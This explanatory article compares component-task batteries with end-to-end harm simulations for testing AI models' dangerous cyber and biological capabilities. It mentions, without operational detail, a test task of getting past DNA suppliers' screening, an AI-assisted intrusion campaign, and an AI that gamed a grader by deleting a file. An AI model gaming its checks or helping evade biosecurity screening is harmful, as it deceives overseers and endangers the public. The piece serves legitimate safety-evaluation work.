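# Testing AI for dangerous capabilities: end-to-end harm simulations compared with batteries of component tasks

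## What are the two kinds of test, and what decision do they serve?

Dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm by itself or help someone else cause it. The assessments mostly concern large cyberattacks and biological or other mass-casualty weapons. Assessors have two main methods. They can break an attack into steps and test the model on each one separately, or they can build a harmless imitation of the whole attack and see how far the model gets, either alone or with a person using it. Assessors often use both methods on the same model, and the results do not always agree.

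These tests measure what a model can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno distinguishes dangerous capability from misalignment. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, and a disobedient model may be harmless. A skill, however impressive, is dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and that depends on who is using it. A state laboratory already has the staff, equipment and materials that a novice lacks, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

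### The decision

A developer with a new model can release it as it is, add safeguards first, limit who gets its strongest features, or hold it back. The large developers have set out in advance some of the conditions that would limit this choice. One is a capability threshold, a level of capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

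The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six of the Forum's members. The thresholds repeatedly describe a model that lets people with little training mount sophisticated attacks, or one that carries out a whole attack without human direction. Their wording differs between firms, which affects the choice of test. Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which a tester can more or less stage. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled person who gets material help in finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities, which suggests testing particular skills with human participants. Several thresholds also depend on words like "significant" or "material" that nobody has defined precisely, so developers still have to use judgement.

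Governments also want to know whether models are dangerous. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 then told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The agencies ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above a classified threshold before the first outside partners get it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary and developers do not need official approval to release a model, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government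 Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what mix of tests it prescribes.

### From a worry to a test

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) derive the test from the decision it serves. They connect the two with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. The sequence of steps from the attacker's intention to the harm is called the pathway.

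In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows this to insiders, people who already work at the power station or the waterworks. Some skills can then be ruled out, since an insider can already program and doesn't need to research the target from outside. The insider probably lacks the skill to move from machine to machine inside the network while still being able to run malicious code, so this becomes the critical capability. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the point where the system's code succeeds in both moving through the network and doing damage 10% of the time.

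If the official had been worried about outsiders, researching the target would have gone back on the list, and the same model might have had a different result. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold during the design phase. Disagreements about the threshold are much harder to settle once everyone knows whether the model reached it.

### One intrusion, tested twice

An outsider who wants a company's protected records might gain a foothold in its network, survey it, get wider permissions on one machine, move to other machines, and finally reach the records.

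A component task tests one step or skill of this pathway by itself. To test the step of obtaining permissions, a tester might give the model a single machine with a planted weakness and a hidden string of text that only a successful intruder could read. The model passes by submitting the string. Security people call this format capture the flag and have long used it in human competitions. A component battery is a set of such tasks, each on its own machine, chosen to cover the pathway. Each task starts fresh, so a model that fails the survey task can still get full marks on the movement task.

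In an end-to-end simulation, also called a full run, the model or the people using it must carry out all or most of the pathway in order. For example, the tester builds an imitation company network and gives the model a goal. The model has to find out for itself which machine matters, and the tester doesn't fill in anything it missed when surveying the network. The network holds no real records, only a stand-in endpoint, which is a harmless goal that replaces the real harm. In a biological simulation, a benign virus can serve the same purpose.

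The UK government's AI Security Institute ran both kinds of test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The institute's end-to-end test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Irregular, a testing company, divides its work in much the same way. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once and averaged 59% on a suite of complete attack workflows. The gap between those two figures doesn't measure the added difficulty of joining steps together, because solving a task once in several tries is an easier standard than solving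 it on average.

Either kind of test can include human participants. When it does, testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one. They usually do this by randomly assigning participants to a group with the model or a group with ordinary resources such as a search engine. A model can do well alone and still give little uplift, for example if a search engine would have helped its users just as much.

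Both designs also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. If testers get less from the model than a competent and persistent user would, the score is too low, a problem called under-elicitation. The AI Security Institute allowed each attempt at its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so its result of 3 in 10 is better read as a minimum.

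### The industry's three types of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report of April 2025, sorts current practice somewhat differently, into three types:

- **Relative capability assessment.** The developer compares a new model with one that it has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, that can settle the matter. It can also settle it if the two are about equal and the new model gets the same safeguards as the old one.
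- **Bottleneck assessment.** The developer tests for specific capabilities whose absence, in the opinion of experts, holds attackers back. If experts believe that novices come to grief over practical laboratory work, the test is whether the model can get them through it.
- **Threat simulation assessment.** The developer simulates substantial segments of a threat scenario from end to end. Novices might attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without.

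Most of the evidence for a bottleneck assessment comes from component tasks, while "threat simulation" is another term for an end-to-end simulation. A bottleneck assessment doesn't have to cover the whole pathway. It assumes that if one necessary step stays out of reach, the rest of the attack doesn't matter, so testers can concentrate on the hard steps. This saves effort but, unlike a threat simulation, it depends on experts having picked the right step. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats, an accepted bottleneck, but helps an attacker in some other way that nobody tested.

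The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the assessments that need the least time and resources. A relative assessment takes days and is usually enough for a model behind the frontier. If it doesn't rule out concern, a bottleneck assessment follows, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model gets past every bottleneck experts can name, the developer may run a threat simulation to estimate how large the risk is and whether the planned safeguards would be adequate, or may put precautionary safeguards in place without one. The Forum treats this order as a conceptual guide. In practice, developers run different types of assessment in parallel or go back and forth between them, and a study with human participants can be useful early on to check whether a supposed bottleneck really is one.

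The Forum also concedes that there "isn't always a precise line" between bottleneck and threat simulation assessments. If the model in the intrusion example must obtain permissions on one machine and then use them to reach a second, the test could be called either a long component task or a short simulation. As tests move from component tasks toward simulations, the model has to carry more over from one step to the next.

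### Four possible results

An assessor who uses both designs on one pathway can get four outcomes. "Passed" here means the model succeeded, which is the worrying result.

| | Full run passed | Full run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Components passed** | The model seems able to do the steps and also to join them into an attack. | The model seems to have the separate skills but not the ability to combine them, unless the run itself held it back. |
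| **Components failed** | The battery seems to have missed a route that the model found, or to have demanded something that the attack does not require. | The model seems to lack the capability, provided that the testers got its best work out of it. |

Results are sometimes mixed, and choosing between the possible explanations takes further work. CSIS cites two examples from biology. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work.

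### Ruling out and showing

One genuine success is in principle enough to show that a model has a capability. Ruling the capability out is harder because it relies on evidence from failures, and a model can fail for reasons that would not stop a real attacker.

One such reason is bad luck. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time, the threshold in the infrastructure example, will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs 29 straight failures. That many attempts is manageable with automated puzzles, but may not be feasible when each full run takes days or involves a laboratory full of volunteers.

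Running more attempts doesn't fix under-elicitation, because a badly equipped model can fail 29 attempts as easily as ten. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to test versions of the model with reduced safety restrictions, to match their effort to what the relevant attackers could manage, and to leave a margin for techniques that people discover after release. It also describes a common criterion for ruling out unacceptable risk, which is that the bottleneck probably remains if a novice with the model still performs well below a human expert on the key technical tasks. This criterion assumes that people far below expert level pose no unacceptable risk, which is a claim about the threat model.

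In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's other simulated network, which represents industrial control equipment. The institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The institute later reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had taken the first result to rule out the capability would have had to withdraw that conclusion, even though no new model had been released.

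A success also depends on the test's conditions. The institute's networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Last Ones shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but not how it would do against well-defended ones.

Missing a dangerous capability may lead to a reckless release, while an overly strict test holds back a useful model. Gekker and colleagues add that overly strict tests may also lose their credibility before a real danger appears. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing any threshold decision on several evaluations, but says that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

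On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Although it had not shown that Astra had the capability, it tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), and at first it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

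A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from end to end. The evidence that OpenAI described on 1 September mainly concerns the first ability. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of exploit development, and in expert-led tests it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had to use some judgement to generalise from those systems to "many". But it did not have to stage a complete attack on a company to reach its decision, because a model can meet the threshold by doing one very difficult part of such an attack.

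## What does a battery of component tasks measure?

A component battery measures whether a model has the skills that experts think attackers lack. No battery can test every skill an attack requires, so most of the work of building one is deciding which skills to test and what score should cause concern.

### From threat model to cut-off

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the company's biology tests. The threat model is a novice who wants to create a known severe biological threat. OpenAI splits the process into stages and looks for the steps where a novice is likely to get stuck. It hypothesizes that a main bottleneck is laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and seldom write down.

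Besides bottlenecks, Gekker and colleagues look for the most difficult parts of an attack and for anything that would let an attacker work on a much larger scale. A skill can matter for scale without being difficult. For example, many people can write a convincing fraudulent email, but hardly anyone could write 10,000 of them, each tailored to its recipient.

The testers then write tasks and decide how to score them. A model should be able to pass only by using the skill in question, which is hard to ensure. Gekker and colleagues mention an AI system that had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Testers also have to choose between all-or-nothing marks and credit for partial progress. All-or-nothing marks are suitable when the concern is a model that attacks by itself. Partial credit is more informative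 when the model would be helping a person, who may be able to complete the remaining steps.

A model's score means little unless testers know how well people do on the same tasks, so they recruit specialists to take the test. OpenAI usually sets its cut-off at the 80th percentile, which only about one specialist in five beats. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a human baseline depends on the participants' time limit, expertise and incentive to do well, and on whether they could look things up. If the specialists were rushed or answering outside their own field, the cut-off will be too low, and a model could pass it without being much use to an attacker.

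### Questions about laboratory work

Question sets are the most common format in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the tests in Anthropic's safety reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

One of the most widely used sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that many older tests measured knowledge retrieval, whereas laboratory success often depends on practical experience. Each of the test's 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture. In the version OpenAI uses, between four and ten statements follow, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing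 on ten statements would succeed about once in a thousand tries (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model OpenAI released in November scored about 61%.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers practical biology research more broadly. Each of its ProtocolQA questions presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the bad result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model has no options to choose from. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. A fourth test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and its cut-off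 is the score from always choosing the experts' most common answer.

Astra had these results:

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra's scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are fairly close. It fails ProtocolQA and passes TroubleshootingBench mainly because the experts found the unpublished procedures in TroubleshootingBench much harder. A pass therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the model.

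The tacit knowledge result depends on how testers treat refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and it counts each refusal as correct to get an upper bound on what the model knows. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which could inflate the score of a model that refuses often if the remaining questions are easier. In its April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found only two models that did better on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. One had refused 35% of the questions and the other over 90%.

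Three of the four results were above the cut-off, so OpenAI is treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It says studies of people working in a real laboratory could still change that conclusion. All four tests measure the model alone, so they can't show whether a novice would know what to ask it or be able to follow its advice.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In cybersecurity, the standard component task is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' best score on Cybench, a public collection of these puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its in-house puzzles because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the puzzles to show differences between them.

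Some newer tests are still hard. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench gives the model source code for 22 challenges, all but one of which involve previously unknown software flaws. Astra solved 10, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. Astra did best against runtimes, the software that executes other programs, solving four of five challenges. It solved five of the 14 challenges involving programs that read files and one of the three involving programs that filter outgoing traffic. Other new tests can barely measure further improvement. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at least once in four attempts.

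### Short agent tasks

An agent task gives the model tools and requires a finished piece of work. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that can join into a longer sequence, finding a way past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot that does the joining. These correspond to successive steps of a possible pathway, but the model does each one separately. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that models beat the experts on well-documented tasks that mostly involve code, and came closer to expert level on tasks that required biological creativity.

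In ReproBAIT, a more demanding SecureBio test, an agent rebuilds published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool.

### Precision, speed and diagnosis

Batteries can be precise because they have many items. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. A margin that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of virology work in general, the 95% margin is between five and six points, which is still far narrower than is possible for most end-to-end simulations. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, a result compatible with a true success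 rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

Testers can also rerun a battery on each new checkpoint, a saved version of the model. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Four days later it reported, among other preliminary findings, that a variant without the outer biological filters refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks. OpenAI sent an updated variant, and SecureBio found that it refused every request. The final report was ready on 13 November, a schedule that a laboratory study with volunteers could hardly have met.

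Component scores also show which step a model is weakest at. On Irregular's separate challenges, Astra's average success rates were 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evading detection. A full run might not have revealed this weakness, because a model that gets stuck early doesn't reach the later steps.

### Covering the whole attack

A battery can only find weaknesses in the steps it includes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that existing methods typically fail to cover all phases of a cyberattack systematically. It proposes mapping tests to the attack chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into stages, from researching the target to the final theft or damage. It also draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that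 real attackers use. The mapping makes untested stages easy to spot. Defenders already plan around the same stages, so they can use the results to decide what to protect first and to imitate attackers who have AI.

The same check reveals a gap in OpenAI's current battery. All six automated cyber tests in Astra's system card involve finding flaws, exploiting them or reverse-engineering software. None requires the model to research an unfamiliar organisation or stay hidden inside its network. Irregular's tests fill some of the gap. OpenAI's emphasis suits its own Critical threshold, but an assessor with a different threat model would need a different battery.

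Having a test for every stage doesn't guarantee that the tests represent those stages well. Gekker and colleagues consider it impractical to build a suite containing every kind of software flaw, because there are so many. They recommend varying the type of flaw, the programming language and the context, and including some overlapping tasks so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky result.

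### What falls between the tasks

Even a battery with good tests for every stage leaves out the work of connecting the stages. The person who writes a task has already chosen the route. A model working on a Sandbox Bench challenge is given the program to attack, while an intruder in a company network may have to choose among hundreds of machines without knowing which is worth a week's effort. Each task also starts fresh, so the model never has to build on its own earlier work and mistakes, as it would in a real attack, where small error rates add up over a long sequence.

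Noticing those mistakes is a separate skill that most troubleshooting questions don't test. ProtocolQA questions state that the experiment went wrong, whereas a novice might not find out for weeks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing LifeSciBench* that many life-science tests cover isolated skills and have clean reference answers. It built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, to try to address these limits. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

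In late 2025, Irregular observed that models were good at individual steps, such as writing a correct command, but poor at sustaining a plan over thousands of interactions, remembering the layout of a network and changing course when a path was blocked. Models have since become much better at all of these, as the full runs of 2026 show. A battery of separate puzzles would not have detected the weakness or the improvement.

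Most component tasks are short, but a longer one can test persistence if someone is willing to pay for the run. OpenAI's experts gave Astra one task, breaking into a hardened browser, and offered no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

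Physical skill is harder to include in a battery. A written answer can't show whether its reader has steady hands or would recognise a contaminated sample. When SecureBio moved its robot task into a real laboratory, a human assistant had to tell the model where the reagents were and send it photographs of the equipment.

### Does one failure rule out the pathway?

Developers who use a bottleneck assessment to argue that a model is safe rely on three premises, any of which can be false: the step is necessary, the attacker can't do it unaided, and the model can't help with it.

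OpenAI uses this argument to conclude that Astra is below its Critical threshold in biology, which covers models that help experts develop dangerous new threats or that complete all the engineering work themselves. OpenAI regards biological design as one of the bottlenecks, and Astra missed the cut-off on all four of the current design tests. Some margins were wide. On predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, the best version scored 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75. On predicting whether variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would package properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary. Four failures on different aspects of design are much better evidence than one, but the conclusion still depends on cut-offs that rest largely on expert judgement.

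Sometimes the attacker has another route. In one task on the exploit benchmark ExploitBench, Astra received a description of a particular flaw and couldn't build a working attack from it. It then recalled a different flaw from the past and used it to take control of the software. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, would have marked this as a failure because it gives credit only for exploiting the intended flaw. That rule is sensible for measuring a specific skill, but a real attacker can use any flaw that works.

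A person can also supply the missing skill. Irregular describes GTG-1002, a real intrusion campaign in which a model helped research targets, develop exploits and plan movement through networks. Some of its output was wrong, including reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The human operators chose the targets, checked the model's work and made the key decisions. An assessor who had tested for full autonomy would have found the model incapable, but the campaign would still have gone ahead. The same thing can happen without a skilled human if one model is good at ideas and another at carrying them out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that most bottleneck assessments miss this combination because they test models one at a time.

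A model may also fail a test despite having the skill being tested. Astra fell short on ProtocolQA, and anyone who treated that test as decisive could have concluded that laboratory work was still a bottleneck. OpenAI gave more weight to the three tests of similar skills that Astra passed, which seems right, since each is an imperfect measure of the same thing. The case for ruling out a pathway is strongest when the model fails several overlapping tests of a step, all by a wide margin, and the attacker in the threat model is a novice working alone. If the attacker is a well-funded team that can hire people with the skills it lacks, even a clear failure on one component does very little to rule out the pathway.

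## How can a harmful pathway be simulated without doing the harm?

An end-to-end simulation includes the connections between steps that a component battery leaves out, but it can't include a real attack. Designers reproduce what they safely and legally can, and use harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. For example, someone who grows a harmless bacterium has shown some of the skill needed to grow a dangerous one, but hasn't had to obtain the dangerous one, hide it or avoid being infected by it.

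### Designing a full run

Designers have to decide what the attacker already has at the start. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains how the AI Security Institute made this choice for its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. The institute assumed that the attacker already had a foothold in the network, because intruders have many ways to get one and the institute was more interested in what they could do next. At the time, it also didn't test whether a model could trick a network's users.

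Evaluators also have to choose which version of the model to test. SecureBio tested the same checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra with all its safeguards, with only the outer filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. The fully protected version is the relevant one if the attacker in the threat model is an ordinary customer, but the unprotected version is more informative if the attacker might steal the model or get around its protections.

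A simulation should have a goal that testers can check without much argument. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Employees who had never done laboratory work had to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and get the bacterium to produce a marker molecule. An instrument then confirmed whether the molecule was present. Some participants could use an AI reasoning model, while the control group had only the internet. Because the organisers supplied the DNA, the study couldn't show whether AI would have helped anyone design or obtain it.

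A run also needs a stopping rule. It can end when someone reaches the goal, when the time or computing budget runs out, or at a point on the pathway where continuing would be unsafe. If the budget is too small, runs that would have succeeded with more time or computing are counted as failures.

Scoring a simulation is harder than scoring a capture-the-flag puzzle, where a computer only has to compare two strings. Ghanem describes dividing a run into checkpoints, or having an automatic grader read the record of the run and summarise where the model got stuck. Testers can also check for the effect, such as whether stolen data left the network or whether an imitation industrial controller changed its behaviour. Checkpoints give partial credit but assume a particular route. A model that finds a shortcut may miss several of them and still reach the goal, so it makes sense to record both the checkpoints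 reached and the final effect.

The last choice is what to compare the results with. For studies with people, the Frontier Model Forum recommends random assignment, enough participants, the same procedure for everyone and blinding where appropriate. Participants will know whether they have an AI model, but the people grading their work don't need to. When a model works alone, the natural comparison is an earlier model or a human specialist on the same task. The Forum also recommends repeating the trial under different conditions, since a single set-up may happen to help or hinder the model.

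### Four kinds of stand-in

Participants can do real laboratory work on a harmless organism, using methods related to the dangerous ones. The Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial, which had 153 participants, both used this approach. A model can also be the main subject. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, the company and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a standard procedure for copying DNA. Over several rounds, the model proposed changes, analysed the laboratory results and tried again, and it came up with a new mechanism. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), OpenAI chose a benign system and tightly controlled the setting to prevent any biosecurity risk. The experiment tested whether a model can learn from real results, an ability that is useful on many pathways, but using a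 simple, well-understood system made the test easier.

A cyberattack can be simulated on a fictional network. The AI Security Institute runs many virtual machines on its own dedicated servers, which lets it install outdated, vulnerable software fairly safely. Ghanem wanted the networks to have several operating systems, firewalls between their parts, false trails, and clues in one place that would help an intruder elsewhere. Software that assembles networks automatically from a stock of weaknesses tends to leave out such clues. Cyber ranges (practice networks) built to train people are often too narrow, because each exercise teaches one particular weakness. Good ranges are also scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

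**A simulated laboratory** uses a computer program to generate experimental results. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* introduces SciGym, in which a model chooses experiments on a simulated biological system and analyses the data. SciGym doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows the appeal of the approach. Real experiments require too much expertise, time and equipment for such testing, but SciGym made it possible to test six models on 137 systems.

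**A real product attacked in isolation.** The test uses real software but no real victim. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During the test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attack. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to V8's maintainers. This is the most realistic of the four stand-ins, which also makes it the riskiest, because a successful run can produce an attack that would work on other people's computers.

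### Project Bacchus

Project Bacchus, the best-known biological simulation, did not involve AI. It was a secret exercise of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The name, which sources spell in several ways, stands for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures. According to *Nevada Test Site*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, the project began in 1997 and imitated the secret weapons programme of a hostile state or terrorist group. In late 1999, scientists began setting up a small laboratory in a closed part of the old nuclear testing ground in Nevada.

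The Bacchus team had to build a working plant, whereas the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s had required young physicists only to design an atomic bomb on paper. The team used cheap, commercially available equipment to make a harmless substitute with properties similar to those of anthrax. In AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), officials said they wanted to learn how difficult and costly such a plant would be to build, and that they didn't intend to disperse what it made. The exercise therefore ended with production and didn't include an attack.

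The team succeeded. *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), on the national security blog emptywheel, quotes a later report saying that people "with no background in the development and production of bioweapons" produced a significant quantity of high-quality material. GlobalSecurity.org calls the quantity small. Both descriptions could be right, since an amount that is small by industrial standards might still matter in an attack.

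Bacchus is good evidence that a team can do this work without experience of weapons programmes. It is much weaker evidence that novices can, because people with no background in weapons may still be well-trained scientists. With only one such team, we can't estimate how often similar teams would succeed. The team also had a government sponsor, a guarded site and no reason to fear arrest or infection.

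Bacchus was still more thorough than most AI evaluations in one respect. Most simulations leave out the need for secrecy, but the agency tested whether the plant gave off "signatures", changes that outsiders could detect. This was only a partial test, because the people looking for signatures knew which building to examine, whereas an intelligence service would have to find it first.

### The Sequitur evaluation

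OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a simulation from the company Sequitur Research that uses no human participants or physical laboratory. Its purpose was to measure how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. Turner (2026) reproduces OpenAI's description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

The model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms, used as proxies, and then design a two-stage assessment to check its initial findings. This would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, interpret data and recover from mistakes, with no human guidance once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility with several resources that the model could use for support.

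Unlike the troubleshooting questions, the Sequitur evaluation required the model to plan its own checks, so a mistake it missed could spoil everything that followed.

Sequitur's simulation supplied an advanced laboratory, whereas the Bacchus team worked with cheap equipment. Sequitur's result is therefore hard to apply to the novice in OpenAI's threat model. A strong performance would be most relevant to an attacker who already controls an automated laboratory or can secretly use someone else's. It would be much less relevant to an untrained person in a rented room, who would have to carry out the model's instructions by hand.

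A simulated laboratory can also go wrong only in ways its software allows. Real samples get mislabelled or contaminated, and real machines drift out of adjustment, often without warning. If the simulation leaves out such problems or makes them easy to recognise, the model will look more capable than it is. If the simulated controls are awkward, or the software doesn't support a sensible experiment, the model will look less capable than it is.

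OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory and has not yet set a threshold for a concerning result. A human baseline would require specialists to work through the same simulated project. Even with that baseline, researchers would still have to show that success in the simulation correlates with success in a real laboratory.

### Which way do the errors go?

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a rigorous study removes some of the problems an attacker would face. The organisers choose the goal and provide the laboratory and materials. But they also impose deadlines and rules that an attacker wouldn't have to follow. The table lists the likely effects of each kind of stand-in.

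| Stand-in | Real obstacles that disappear | Artificial obstacles that may appear | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless organism | Obtaining the dangerous organism; secrecy; danger of infection | Short deadline; unfamiliar equipment; ban on outside help | Overstates success if materials and secrecy are the hard part; understates it if attackers mostly need more time |
| Fictional network | Getting in, if the tester provides a foothold; active defenders; risk of arrest | One fixed target; limited computing budget; restricted tools | Overstates the danger to well-defended networks; may understate the danger to the weakest of many targets |
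| Simulated laboratory | Obtaining materials; secrecy; physical skill; danger of infection; failures that the software doesn't include | Unfamiliar controls; experiments that the software doesn't allow | Overstates what a novice could do by hand; unclear for an attacker with an automated laboratory |
| Real product in isolation | Reaching a victim; avoiding detection; updates that arrive during the attack | Time limit; restricted tools | Small error for breaking the product; overstates success in a whole attack |

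The fixed target in the second row is easy to overlook. A model in a cyber range has to attack the network it is given, while a criminal who wants money can try a thousand companies and focus on the one with the worst security.

The lack of defenders in simulations is a more familiar problem. Ghanem said in early 2025 that the first thing to check was probably whether a model could avoid being caught by a monitoring system. More than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview still faced no active defenders on the institute's networks.

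The errors on the two sides don't cancel predictably. Suppose that 20% of teams complete a biological simulation with a two-month deadline. If only half of real attackers could get the materials, half of those would avoid discovery, and extra time wouldn't help, the real success rate would be 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Suppose instead that a year of work would raise the completion rate to 60%, and that 80% of attackers would get past each of the other two obstacles. The real rate would be about 38% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8). The simulation's 20% is too high under the first set of assumptions and too low under the second. Both sets are invented, but a reasonable person could hold either.

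A control group helps with only part of this. If 20% of people with a model finish and 10% of people without one do, but only a quarter of either group could really have obtained the materials, the rates fall to 5% and 2.5%. The model still doubles the chance of success, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.5. If the model would also have doubled people's chances of getting the materials, the rates become 10% and 2.5%, a fourfold difference. The study would then have overstated how often attackers would succeed and understated how much the model would multiply their chances.

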